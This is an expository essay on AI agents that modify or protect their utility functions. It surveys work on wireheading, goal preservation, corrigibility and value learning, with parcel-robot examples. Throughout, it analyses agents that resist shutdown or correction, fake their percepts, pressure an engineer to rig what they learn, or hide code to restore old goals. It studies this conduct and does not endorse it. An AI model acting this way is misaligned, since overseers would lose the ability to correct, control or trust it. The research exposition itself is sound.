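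Suppose the parcel robot has ten steps left and would earn a reward of 0.6 at each without the operation. The operation takes up the present step, during which the robot earns nothing, and the robot then stands still for the other nine. The right choice depends on whether the operation supplies the reward or changes the utility function.

In the simpler case, the robot's utility is its latest reward, and the environment gives a simpleton the full reward of 1 at every step. Accepting is worth 9 × 1 = 9 and refusing is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6. The utility function never changes, so all four agents value the offer the same way and accept it. Accepting removes the robot's ability to choose, but no choice could have earned it more than 1 per step.

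LessWrong's short reference entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer in these terms and concludes that a utility-maximising agent would accept. It also warns about an agent that accepts because it wrongly believes it has such an offer. That agent can't recover from the mistake because it can no longer act. If the operation has a probability *p* of leaving the robot motionless and unrewarded, accepting is worth 9 × (1 − p), and the robot should refuse when *p* is above one third.

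Heinisch considered the case where the operation changes the function. The robot still becomes a simpleton, but instead of receiving more reward it gets a new utility function that gives 1 to everything. By the original delivery function, standing still is worth 0. The agents now disagree:

| Agent | Accept | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 | 6 | Refuse |
| Realistic | 0 + 9 × 0 = 0 | 6 | Refuse |
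| Hedonistic | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | 6 | Accept |
| Hindsight | 10 × 1 = 10 | 6 | Accept |

LessWrong's conclusion therefore fails for a realistic agent in this version. The ignorant agent makes the right choice by its own standard, but only because the operation would take up a step. It expects to go on delivering parcels afterwards, so if the operation took no time, it would value both options at 6.

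The hedonistic agent accepts the operation because it loses 0.6 at the present step, which its current function still scores, and gains 0.4 at each of nine later steps. Heinisch's general condition is that the immediate loss must be smaller than the total later gain. With only one later step, the agent would refuse, because it would lose 0.6 to gain 0.4. It would also refuse if deliveries already earned it 0.95 per step, because it would lose 0.95 now and gain only 0.05 at each of the nine later steps. It would then need at least 20 later steps to accept. Heinisch compares agents that accept to people who choose bliss over the ability to pursue their goals, especially when they have poor prospects of achieving much.

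The hindsight agent has no such threshold, because its new function also applies to the present step and all earlier ones. If the robot had already worked for 90 steps at 0.6 each, accepting the operation would raise its total from 60 to 100. A hindsight agent with a long, mediocre past therefore has more to gain from the operation than one with a short past.

### Why a hedonistic agent adopts an easy function

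Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always do best by adopting a function *u*′ that gives 1 to every history. The proof uses only the fact that utility never exceeds 1.

Take any policy π. Its hedonistic value is the expected sum

V(h) = E[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ × uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² × uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]

Each utility is at most 1, so this cannot exceed

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

A policy that always selects *u*′ receives a utility of exactly 1 at every step, whatever its world actions and percepts, so its value equals the upper limit and the policy is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 10. A robot that expected a utility of 0.6 per step forever if it kept its current utility function would value that future at 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it would strictly prefer to switch to *u*′.

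Everitt and colleagues note that the result holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts how its policy will change. The agent expects to stop playing chess well or delivering parcels, but does not count these failures as a loss, because by then its utility function will score them at 1.

Heinisch's hedonistic agent sometimes refuses the Simpleton Gambit, whereas the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues never has a reason to refuse *u*′, because the new function takes effect at a different time in each model. In Heinisch's version, the current function scores the present step, so the agent loses some utility by changing. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the function that an action selects also scores the result of that same action, so the agent loses none.

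The theorem shows that adopting *u*′ is an optimal policy, but there may be others. An agent that was certain to earn 1 at every step with its existing function would be indifferent between keeping it and adopting *u*′. An agent that could not find a way to install *u*′ might still install a function that was easier to satisfy than its existing one, such as one that gave 0.9 instead of 0.6 for each delivery.

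It is odd to call *u*′ the most desirable function to have, because a function that always gives 1 ranks no outcome above any other. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it represents the same preferences as a function that always gives 0. Yet a hedonistic agent values a life with the first at 10 and a life with the second at 0. The agent is best understood as maximising the number its utility calculator outputs, which makes it very similar to a reward-maximiser whose reward comes from inside. In this sense its goal never changes, even when its utility function does. Everitt and colleagues count the agent as a failure because they measure performance by its initial function, *u*₁, which they assume describes what the designer wanted.

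Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the utility function from wireheading, a word they reserve for tampering with evidence or reward that comes from the environment. But the practical dangers overlap. After adopting *u*′, the chess-playing agent that found a bug in its text interface only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to receive its scores and is hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to each case.

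Part of the answer is probably how the agent values death. If steps after a shutdown count as zero, as missing probability does in AIXI, the altered robot loses all of its remaining 10 units when it is shut down. It loses nothing by defending itself, because *u*′ gives every world action the same score. If the robot also gave 1 to each step after its shutdown, it would have no reason to resist. Ring and Orseau also find self-preservation in an agent that can fake its own rewards with a delusion box, in a world that might turn it into a simpleton. The agent can earn the full reward as long as its code stays intact, so under their assumptions the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

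### Why an ignorant agent is indifferent

Ignorant agents have no desire for an easier function, but nothing in their calculations opposes one either. Everitt and colleagues prove this by comparing two policies, π and π̃, that differ in a single modification. After some history *h*, both take the world action ǎ, but π keeps the delivery function and π̃ selects the patrol function. Everywhere else they prescribe the same actions, and neither lets its choices depend on past modifications. The proof goes through the parts of the formula in order:

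- The world action is the same, and beliefs ignore modifications, so both policies give each possible percept *e* the same probability.
- The agent scores the result with its present function *u*ₜ, which also ignores modifications, so *u*ₜ(hǎe) is the same for both.
- The ignorant agent assumes that the policy it is evaluating will choose all later actions. From this point on π and π̃ choose the same actions, so the remaining value V(hǎe) is the same too.

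Both policies therefore have the value

Σₑ ρ(e | h, ǎ) × [uₜ(hǎe) + γ × V(hǎe)]

The error is in the third step. Once the robot has the patrol function, neither π nor π̃ will control it, and it will start to patrol. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each delivery is worth 0.6, the ignorant robot values both options at 6. If it happens to select the patrol function, it makes one more delivery and then none, which is worth only 0.6 by the delivery function.

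An indifferent agent might still keep its function by luck, but a small side effect can easily determine its choice. Suppose a shortcut takes the robot past a faulty terminal that installs the patrol function, and the shortcut saves battery charge worth 0.01. The theorem no longer applies directly, because the two routes involve different world actions. But by the same reasoning, the robot values the shortcut at 6.01 and the long way at 6, so it takes the shortcut and gets 0.61.

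The ignorant robot's indifference also relies on the assumption that percepts do not depend on modifications. Suppose an engineer inspects the robot after every step and switches it off if its utility function has changed. If the robot's world model included the engineer, it would predict that adopting the patrol function leads to one more delivery and then nothing. Even an ignorant robot would then value the patrol function at 0.6 and avoid it. But it would keep its current function only because the engineer would otherwise switch it off, and it would become indifferent again once the inspections stopped.

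Dualistic agents are typically ignorant in this sense, because they cannot represent an action that alters themselves. A better world model might not fix this. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose model covers its own modification could still maximise the ignorant value, if its formula kept using the current policy to predict later actions. *V* must instead use the policy that the new function will produce. A robot with this corrected formula is a realistic agent, and it values the patrol function at 0.6 and the delivery function at 6. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only modifications that are harmless according to its first utility function.

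## Why an agent would protect its utility function, and when it would not

A realistic robot values its delivery function at 6 and the patrol function at 0.6, so it has a reason to keep the first. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would have such a reason, whatever its goal. He calls the result a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The argument has five premises:

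1. The agent takes the actions that it predicts will best achieve its goals.
2. It can change its own software or hardware, and can predict how a changed version would act.
3. A new utility function would alter everything the agent does from then on.
4. A version with a different function would usually achieve less by the present function, and might even work against it.
5. The agent judges the change by its present function.

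The agent will therefore usually avoid changing its utility function, and will try to prevent anything else from changing it.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) illustrates the fourth premise with a book-loving agent that might acquire the goal of burning books through a random fault or an arsonist's suggestion. The argument does not extend to the rest of the agent's code. Omohundro expects agents to seek faster algorithms because these help with almost any goal. He doubts that designers could prevent this by giving an agent an aversion to changing itself, because the agent might build a second machine to do the computation it could not do itself.

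Premises 2 and 5 together describe a realistic agent, so the argument does not apply to ignorant or hedonistic ones.

Even for a realistic agent, a useful precaution may not be worth taking. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the argument that because survival would help an agent achieve many different goals, agents with those goals are likely to pursue survival. Omohundro's argument includes a similar step. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a power surge will install the patrol function and reduce the robot's value from 6 to 0.6. Preventing this is worth 0.01 × 5.4 = 0.054, so the robot should not give up 0.1 for a surge protector. The paper also points out that an agent may have many final goals. A new function that kept most of them would do less harm. If the surge reduced the robot's value only to 5.8, preventing it would be worth just 0.002.

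In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a deeper objection. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its goals, but they argue that it doesn't require the agent to keep those goals. Suppose the robot stops caring about deliveries at noon. It makes deliveries before noon and no longer has that goal afterwards, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time.

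This is convincing if the goal simply lapses, but less so if the robot has to do something first, such as plug itself into a terminal. When it decides whether to plug itself in, it still has its delivery goal, under which plugging in is worth 0.6 and driving on is worth 6. The comparison assumes that the robot's goal includes later deliveries, since a robot that cared only about the present step would have no reason to avoid the terminal. The paper may therefore be right that rationality alone does not require goal preservation. The theorems below are unaffected because they assume an agent that scores every future step by its present utility function.

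### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a similar principle into a theoretical design, the Gödel machine. This program can rewrite any part of its own source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It does not make rewrites that would leave expected utility unchanged. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can rewrite even its utility function, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to its current one.

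Suppose the parcel robot were a Gödel machine and found a faster way to plan its routes. It would try to prove, from axioms about its hardware and surroundings, that the new planner would increase its expected utility. If those axioms were true, it could never prove the same of the patrol function, because adopting that function would reduce its deliveries.

Because the machine requires a proof, it will pass over a real improvement if no proof exists or if it fails to find one. A proof also depends on its axioms, so a machine with a false axiom about a faulty terminal might prove that connecting to the terminal would be useful.

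### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard considers an agent that can choose a new policy without proving anything. In his model, a policy π returns an action *a* and the policy π′ that the agent will use next. Its value after the history *h* is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) × v(π′, hae)

Hibbard's agent, π*, chooses the action and successor that together have the highest value, and breaks ties in favour of keeping π*. According to Proposition 4, this agent never replaces itself if the discount factor is constant and the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.

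The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after some history, taking an action *a* with a different successor σ is better than every option that keeps π*. Then it is better than taking *a* and keeping π*. Those two options give each percept the same probability, so σ must be worth more than π* after some percept. At that point the present utility is the same for both, so σ must choose a better pair of action and successor than π* does. This is impossible, because π* always chooses the best pair available.

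Hibbard explains that the agent can still improve its world model under this proposition, because the framework already includes updating its predictions from its history.

Hibbard's result depends on the rule for ties, which is a serious limitation. Without the rule, π* might choose a successor with the same value as itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that Hibbard proves only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, and other optimal policies might not. They add that the proposition holds even for ignorant agents. The ignorant robot is indifferent between the delivery and patrol functions, so only the rule for ties would make it keep the delivery function.

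### A theorem about every optimal policy

Everitt and colleagues prove a stronger result, Theorem 16, which allows the agent to break ties in any way. It concerns a realistic agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal by its first utility function, *u*₁. Let πₜ be the policy that the agent has at step *t*, after any modifications. For every history *h* that the agent's own choices can lead to,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

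Here *Q*₁ is the expected utility by *u*₁, taking into account how modifications will affect later choices. The agent may have rewritten itself many times by step *t*, but its action is still as good, by its first utility function, as the one its first policy would have taken. The proof has six steps:

1. The first policy acts optimally by *u*₁, by assumption.
2. Suppose that the policy at step *t* also acts optimally by *u*₁. It has to choose a world action, ǎ, and a successor.
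3. Compare choosing some successor σ with choosing π₁, with the same world action in both cases. Beliefs and utilities ignore modifications, so each percept has the same probability and the present step has the same utility.
4. After any percept, σ can do no better than π₁, because π₁ is optimal. Suppose σ does worse after a percept *e*, by an amount *d*.
5. Choosing σ then lowers expected utility by at least γ × ρ(e | h, ǎ) × d. This is more than zero, because the model gives every percept a positive probability.
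6. Choosing σ would therefore not be optimal, which contradicts step 2. The policy at step *t* must choose a successor that acts optimally after every percept, and the same argument then applies to that successor.

Suppose a new version of the robot's code differs from the old one only in making the robot abandon its parcels if a fire alarm sounds. If the probability of an alarm at the next step is 0.001 and abandoning the parcels would reduce utility by 5, the new code lowers expected utility by 0.9 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0045. A robot with an optimal policy will reject the new code, because it contains no other change that could offset even this small loss.

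The agent may still make changes that do no harm. The robot could adopt code that passes a pillar on the left instead of the right, if both routes are equally good. It could also adopt a utility function that halves every score, since this would lead to the same choices. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will keep acting well by its original utility function, but its calculator may later compute a different one.

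Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because the paper's measure of performance is the same quantity that these agents maximise. How much we can learn about a real agent from the theorem depends mainly on the theorem's assumptions.

### Testing the assumptions

No physical agent is likely to start with an optimal policy. An optimal policy also leaves nothing to improve, so the theorem does not cover an agent that rewrites itself to think better, which is the case that most interested Omohundro. Such an agent has to estimate how good each rewrite would be. Suppose the robot knows that its present code is worth 6 but may overestimate a rewrite by up to 0.05. It might accept a rewrite worth 5.96, and after 25 similar mistakes its code would be worth only 5, unless it had kept an older version to return to. Considering more rewrites could make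 this worse, because the rewrite that looks best is then more likely to be one the robot has overestimated.

In the model, the agent also knows fully what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues see replacing this knowledge with a general ability to learn the consequences as an important next step.

An agent that starts with a deliberately imperfect policy may remove the imperfection. Designers sometimes make an agent take random actions so that it explores its environment. If the robot acts at random on 5 per cent of steps and earns nothing then, it expects 0.57 per step instead of 0.6, so it calculates that it would gain by switching the exploration off. Everitt and colleagues note that this could leave a realistic agent with a wrong world model, because even an agent that plans perfectly from its beliefs may explore too little.

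The proof would also fail if the agent assigned zero probability to something that could happen. A robot that considered fire alarms impossible would expect no loss from adopting code that would make it abandon its parcels during an alarm.

Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption that an agent's beliefs don't depend on modifications to itself as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But the assumption is false if others can inspect the agent, as the engineer inspected the ignorant robot, and treat it differently as a result. The agent may then have a good reason to change its utility function.

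The theorem also covers only changes that the agent makes itself. Hibbard's proposition has a similar restriction, but Ring and Orseau consider environments that can read and write the agent's program. Suppose that after every step there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault will permanently install the patrol function. By the delivery function, the robot's future is then worth

0.6 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 5.5

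instead of 6, so the robot would give up as much as 0.5 for a shield that prevented the fault. If it had no shield and the fault occurred, it would become a realistic agent with the patrol function, and would then have a reason to protect that function against an engineer who wanted to restore the old one. Realistic agents protect whichever function they currently have, including one that their designers specified badly.

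### Unreached histories and faked percepts

The theorem allows a successor to act badly after histories that the agent's own choices would never produce. Suppose the robot's policy never takes it down the basement ramp. The robot could then adopt code that would make it drive into a wall after going down the ramp, because this flaw does not affect its expected utility.

The flaw should never matter as long as the robot follows its policy. It could matter if an electrical fault sent the motors a command to drive down the ramp. The robot would then have a history that its policy could not have produced, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that it acts well. An unexpected percept does not cause the same problem, because the proof covers every possible percept.

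The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with percepts. Everitt and colleagues point out that their realistic chess-playing agent would not replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, because it would then win fewer games and receive less reward. But it might alter the chessboard program to receive a high reward without winning. Its utility function scores the reward it receives, so this change would have high utility.

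Protecting a utility function can therefore preserve a mistake in it. If the parcel robot's function gives high utility to camera images of a red door, a realistic version of the robot will keep that function and hang a photograph of a red door in front of its camera. Omohundro points out that a chess robot whose goal is to maximise an internal count of its wins can increase the count directly.

### When others can read the function

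Omohundro lists some exceptions to his argument. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and reveals this to a possible attacker. Revenge may use up the agent's resources, but the attacker might leave the agent alone because it expects to suffer for attacking. In that case, the change makes the agent better off as judged by its original utility function.

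Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extend this idea to promises, bargaining and blackmail. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. They give three conditions that probably account for most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function: it expects the change to bring better results by its old function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its function.

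Suppose Alice can hold the lift for the parcel robot today, which would give the robot 10 units of utility. She will do this only if she expects the robot to carry her boxes tomorrow, which would lower its utility by 3. Under its present utility function, the robot will have no reason to carry the boxes once it has used the lift. Alice foresees this and lets the lift go, so the robot gets 0. But suppose the robot promises to carry the boxes and adds a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise to its utility function. If Alice can verify the change, she knows the robot will prefer losing 3 to losing 5. She holds the lift, the robot carries her boxes the next day, and it gets 10 − 3 = 7 by its original function.

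This does not contradict Theorem 16, because Alice's response makes the robot's percepts depend on its modifications. The robot does not strictly need a new function, since a lock that forced it to carry the boxes would earn it the same 7 if Alice could inspect the lock. A reputation for honesty might also work if the two expected to deal with each other often. But Miller and colleagues argue that reputation means less for an agent that can rewrite itself, because it could cheat someone and then regain trust by installing an honest function.

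But a general commitment to honesty can be a disadvantage. In another example, an agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it is unsure which kind it faces. Suppose the agent loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its claims and raids the fields, so the agent always loses 2. If everyone knows that the agent cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is. The attacker can then infer from silence that the castle is weak, so the agent loses 10 half the time, or 5 on average.

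An agent can sometimes bargain better by changing its utility function. If two agents must agree how to divide $100 or get nothing, one may get $80 if the other can see that it would rather have nothing than accept less. If both adopt such a utility function, both get nothing. The best function therefore depends on what other agents will do, which the agent may be unable to predict.

### A series of agreed changes

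Each change to an agent's utility function may look good by the function it has at the time, but a series of changes can be disastrous by its original function. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one agent wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. They become allies and give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third agent then threatens war unless they adopt its function, which values thumbtacks and penalises paperclips.

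Suppose the first agent would have obtained 40 paperclips alone, and the alliance expects 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks even if there is a war. Accepting the third agent's terms would yield no paperclips and 120 thumbtacks. By the shared function, war is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50 and accepting is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 120 = 60, so both allies accept. By the first agent's original function, its expected outcome rose from 40 to 50 when it joined the alliance and fell to 0 when the allies accepted, and it now has a function that opposes its original goal.

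The agent could have protected itself by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original function. But this condition would make it a less reliable ally, because the thumbtack agent could not be sure how long its new interest in thumbtacks would last. An agent would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed when it had not, or could hide a program that later restored its old function. Others would have a reason to look for such tricks, and so would the changed agent, because it would not want its old function back.

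Miller and colleagues expect little change of this kind in an agent so powerful that it doesn't need to care how others treat it. At the other extreme, they imagine many equally advanced agents competing for scarce resources, where any agent even slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. If giving more weight to pleasing or deterring others brings in more resources, every survivor will eventually give almost all its weight to this and almost none to its original goal. This prediction assumes that the agents do not agree on a limit, and Miller and colleagues are uncertain whether they would.

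### Functions that refer to themselves and functions that cost less

An agent can also gain by replacing its utility function if that function refers to the contents of the agent's memory. Omohundro's example is a function that measures how long the agent's stored function has the value zero. Suppose the robot's function gives 1 to each step at which its calculator is computing a function that always returns 0. Keeping this function gives the robot no utility, whereas installing the zero function makes each later step worth 1 by the original function, even though the calculator will then return 0. Theorem 16 excludes this case by assuming that utilities do not depend on modifications. Omohundro considers such a function obscure and unlikely to be what designers want.

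His remaining exception is a utility function that takes up a lot of memory, where the agent may gain by deleting parts it does not expect to use. Suppose the parcel robot has detailed instructions for a building that has closed, and deleting them would free memory worth 0.01. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the building will reopen, and the robot would then lose 5 for lack of the instructions, the expected loss is 0.005. This is less than the gain of 0.01, so the robot should delete them. It will almost certainly act as it would have with the full function, while using less memory.

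### Whether a capable agent needs a fixed goal

So far the agent has judged its whole future by one utility function at a time. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why a capable agent should have this structure, which the post calls a wrapper. An outermost process with one fixed goal controls when the agent uses each of its skills, and nothing inside the wrapper can change the goal. But most of the agent's ability lies in its skills, since a goal such as making paperclips contains no information about how to win at chess.

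People do not seem to have a wrapper, which is the main evidence that an agent does not need one. Humans became much more capable than other apes, yet their goals often change, and they frequently accept or welcome this. nostalgebraist agrees that an agent with a wrapper would protect its goal, but asks why training or natural selection would produce such an agent. Money-pump arguments do not answer this, because they are about whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not whether they stay the same over time. The answer affects how dangerous an agent would be, since one more like a person might have moral doubts and be open to persuasion.

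One reply under *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* compares an agent with changing goals to a group of agents fighting over resources. In its example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. As a human, she has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Otherwise, she may keep turning on a switch that the werewolf keeps turning off, which wastes effort on both sides. The two might instead agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Both versions of Alice would gain from having a stable goal, although they disagree about which goal it should be.

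This reply explains why an agent that is already realistic would try to stabilise its goals. It does not show that every capable agent cares so much about what happens after its goals change. Many students suspect that they will care more about money at forty, but few try to prevent it. The werewolf is also an unusually hostile successor, and an agent would have much less to fear from gradual changes.

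Another reply is that training and self-modification tend to make goals more stable, because an agent that pursues the same goal for longer has more influence over the future. A later commenter on the post thinks this is almost certainly false, even for extremely powerful systems, because what an AI system learns depends heavily on its training data, and because the same argument would imply that people automatically act strategically, which they don't. Both sides are making predictions about how training works. We can't use Theorem 16 or Hibbard's proposition to settle the disagreement, because both assume an agent that already has a utility function.

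A more modest reply is that an agent with shifting goals would still pursue resources and other things that are useful for most goals. This seems plausible, but it supports goal preservation less than the other items on Omohundro's list, because an agent whose goals keep shifting is evidently not preserving them very well.

One could also define a person's utility function to include the process by which their preferences change, so that the function is fixed by definition. But we could not tell from this definition whether the person would resist a particular change, which is what the argument for goal preservation is supposed to predict.

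Another answer to nostalgebraist is that a learning system has many values, rather than one fixed goal or no stable goals, and that different situations bring out these values to different degrees. When its existing values give little guidance, it may adopt a new one, but the existing values limit what it will accept. For example, someone who believes in kindness and honesty might take up utilitarianism to choose between charities. If utilitarianism then implied that they should steal, they might use it only for charitable giving or reject it. They would be protecting some of what they care about while letting the rest develop.

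*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a biological version of the objection. Evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, but organisms do not pursue this as one central goal. They rely on many different mechanisms throughout the body that serve as proxies for it. Large language models also seem unlike agents with a single goal, since their answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values. The paper attributes their success to this ability to adapt to context.

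A model that gives inconsistent answers may still have a single utility function that takes context into account, but the inconsistency makes it harder to say what the model would be protecting. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rank outcomes more consistently. Their finding concerns a model's preferences at one time, so it does not settle whether the model would protect them. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which a model learns that training will change its preferences and has a way to prevent this.

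## Agents meant to have their utility function learned or corrected

A realistic agent protects its utility function even when its designers made a mistake in it. To avoid this, designers might build an agent that starts out uncertain about what to value and learns this from evidence. Or they might adjust the agent's utilities so that it gains nothing by preventing a correction.

### Learning what to value

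Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls an agent that learns its values a value learner. Its designers give it a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. According to the definition quoted in LessWrong's *value learning*, the rule assigns each candidate *U* a probability P(U | h) given the history *h*. To value an action, the agent averages over both the possible histories and the candidates:

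Q(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here each *h* is a complete history that might follow the action *a*.

Suppose the parcel robot does not know whether a parcel belongs in the mail room or the laboratory, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The right delivery is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so delivering at once has an expected utility of 5. Asking someone first reduces utility by 1 but settles the question, so it is worth 9, and the robot asks.

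The calculation favours asking only because the robot scores each future with the probabilities it would have in that future. If it kept using 0.5 after hearing "laboratory", the delivery would score 5 − 1 = 4, and asking would seem pointless. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point using a drone that has to deliver a sandwich.

A value learner resembles the hedonistic agent in this respect, but it cannot gain just by installing an easier function, because its rule determines which events can change its probabilities. A fault that made its calculator return 1 for everything would not be evidence that everything is worth 1. *Value learners & wireheading* concludes that value learning does not permit wireheading in the traditional sense. But this protection depends entirely on the rule. If the rule counts a message on a certain screen as evidence, the robot may be able to write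 the message itself.

### One uncertain function or a series of functions

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, distinguishes two ways to model an agent whose values change. The agent could have a probability distribution over values and update it, or it could be a series of agents that each have different values. Only a series involves a real change of utility function, because we can combine a value learner's candidates into a single function over complete histories:

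u(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

This function stays the same throughout the agent's life. When the robot learns that the parcel belongs in the laboratory, it acts differently but still maximises *u*. If an engineer replaces the delivery function with the patrol function, the robot starts to maximise that instead.

Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which an agent tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is. A request to shut down is evidence that shutting down is best, so the agent accepts.

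Suppose the robot thinks an errand has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to Ana and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Running the errand at once is worth 2. Letting Ana decide is worth 6 if she always decides correctly, and 6 − 10*p* if she makes a mistake with probability *p*. The robot should therefore let her decide if *p* is below 0.4. Now suppose the robot learns more and puts the chance that the errand is good at 0.99. Acting is worth 9.8 and letting Ana decide is worth 9.9 − 10*p*, so the robot should let her decide only if *p* is below 0.01. The more confident the robot becomes, the less it expects to gain from letting anyone stop it, even if its confidence is unjustified.

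A value learner also does not accept corrections to its learning rule. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of programmers who tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would resist being switched off to stop it from drugging people, because its rule assigns zero probability to satisfaction being the wrong goal. The agent has a reason to protect *u*, and in the formula *u* includes P(U | h).

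### Rigging the evidence

A value learner may also be able to choose what it learns. Suppose the robot has two candidate functions, each with a probability of 0.5. It can achieve 10 by the first and 2 by the second, and serving the first achieves nothing for the second. The robot can ask an engineer which is right, or it can pressure the engineer into naming the first:

| Plan | Value by the learned function | Value by the original probabilities |
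|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly and serve the function named | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Force the answer to be the first function | 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

If the learning rule counts a forced answer as evidence, the robot forces the answer. It then does no better, judged by the original probabilities, than if it had maximised the first utility function without asking anyone.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have. A candidate reward function *R* assigns a number to each complete history. After a complete history *h*, a learning process gives each candidate a probability P(R | h).

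- A process is unriggable if the average function that the agent expects to learn is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable.
- A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule that fixes the probability of each function in each possible environment μ, and the agent's learning follows from what it finds out about the environment: P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the environments. Otherwise it is influenceable.

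The robot's process is riggable because asking honestly leads, on average, to an equal mixture of the two functions, while applying pressure leads only to the first.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. This process can be uninfluenceable or riggable, depending on the child's beliefs about the parents. If the child believes that the parents always agree and that either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child is certain that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

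If the parents' answers are independent and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But the process is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", a parent's answer can settle the question only if the career they name is the right one, and no fact about the world could make both answers correct.

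An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

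### What the two properties guarantee

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments leads to the same average function after every history, so the two processes give every policy the same value.

The converse is less reassuring than it might seem, because the new process may use functions that nobody intended. For example, when the parents' answers are independent, Armstrong and colleagues construct a process that assigns the function 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to the world where both would say "banker". In that world, success as a doctor lowers the child's utility. The process assigns an equal mixture of the banker and doctor functions to the worlds where the parents disagree. If the child hears "banker" from its mother,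 the average over the two remaining worlds is the banker function, as before.

An agent that can influence which utility function it learns may choose a policy that is worse than another by every candidate function. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Banking is worth 10 by the banker function, medicine is worth 1 by the doctor function, and asking the mother lowers both scores by 1. The child asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than 1, even though in this simple model asking the father would have scored 1 more by either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice with certainty, but that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate functions would lead the agent to make one.

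They tested this on a grid of 12 squares. The agent can collect money, worth 10 by the banker function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 by the doctor function. Each turn costs 0.1. The father stands closer than the mother, and the researchers treat whatever the mother would say as correct. They trained one agent to accept the first answer it hears, and another to maximise the function that the mother would name if asked. The last column below is for the second agent, and the three columns before it are for the first:

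| Beliefs about the parents | What the agent does | Its expected reward by its own process | Its true expected reward | True expected reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then collects the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and collects the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
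| Same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its process counts only what she says. In the second, it avoids an unwelcome answer by not asking, so banking keeps a probability of one half.

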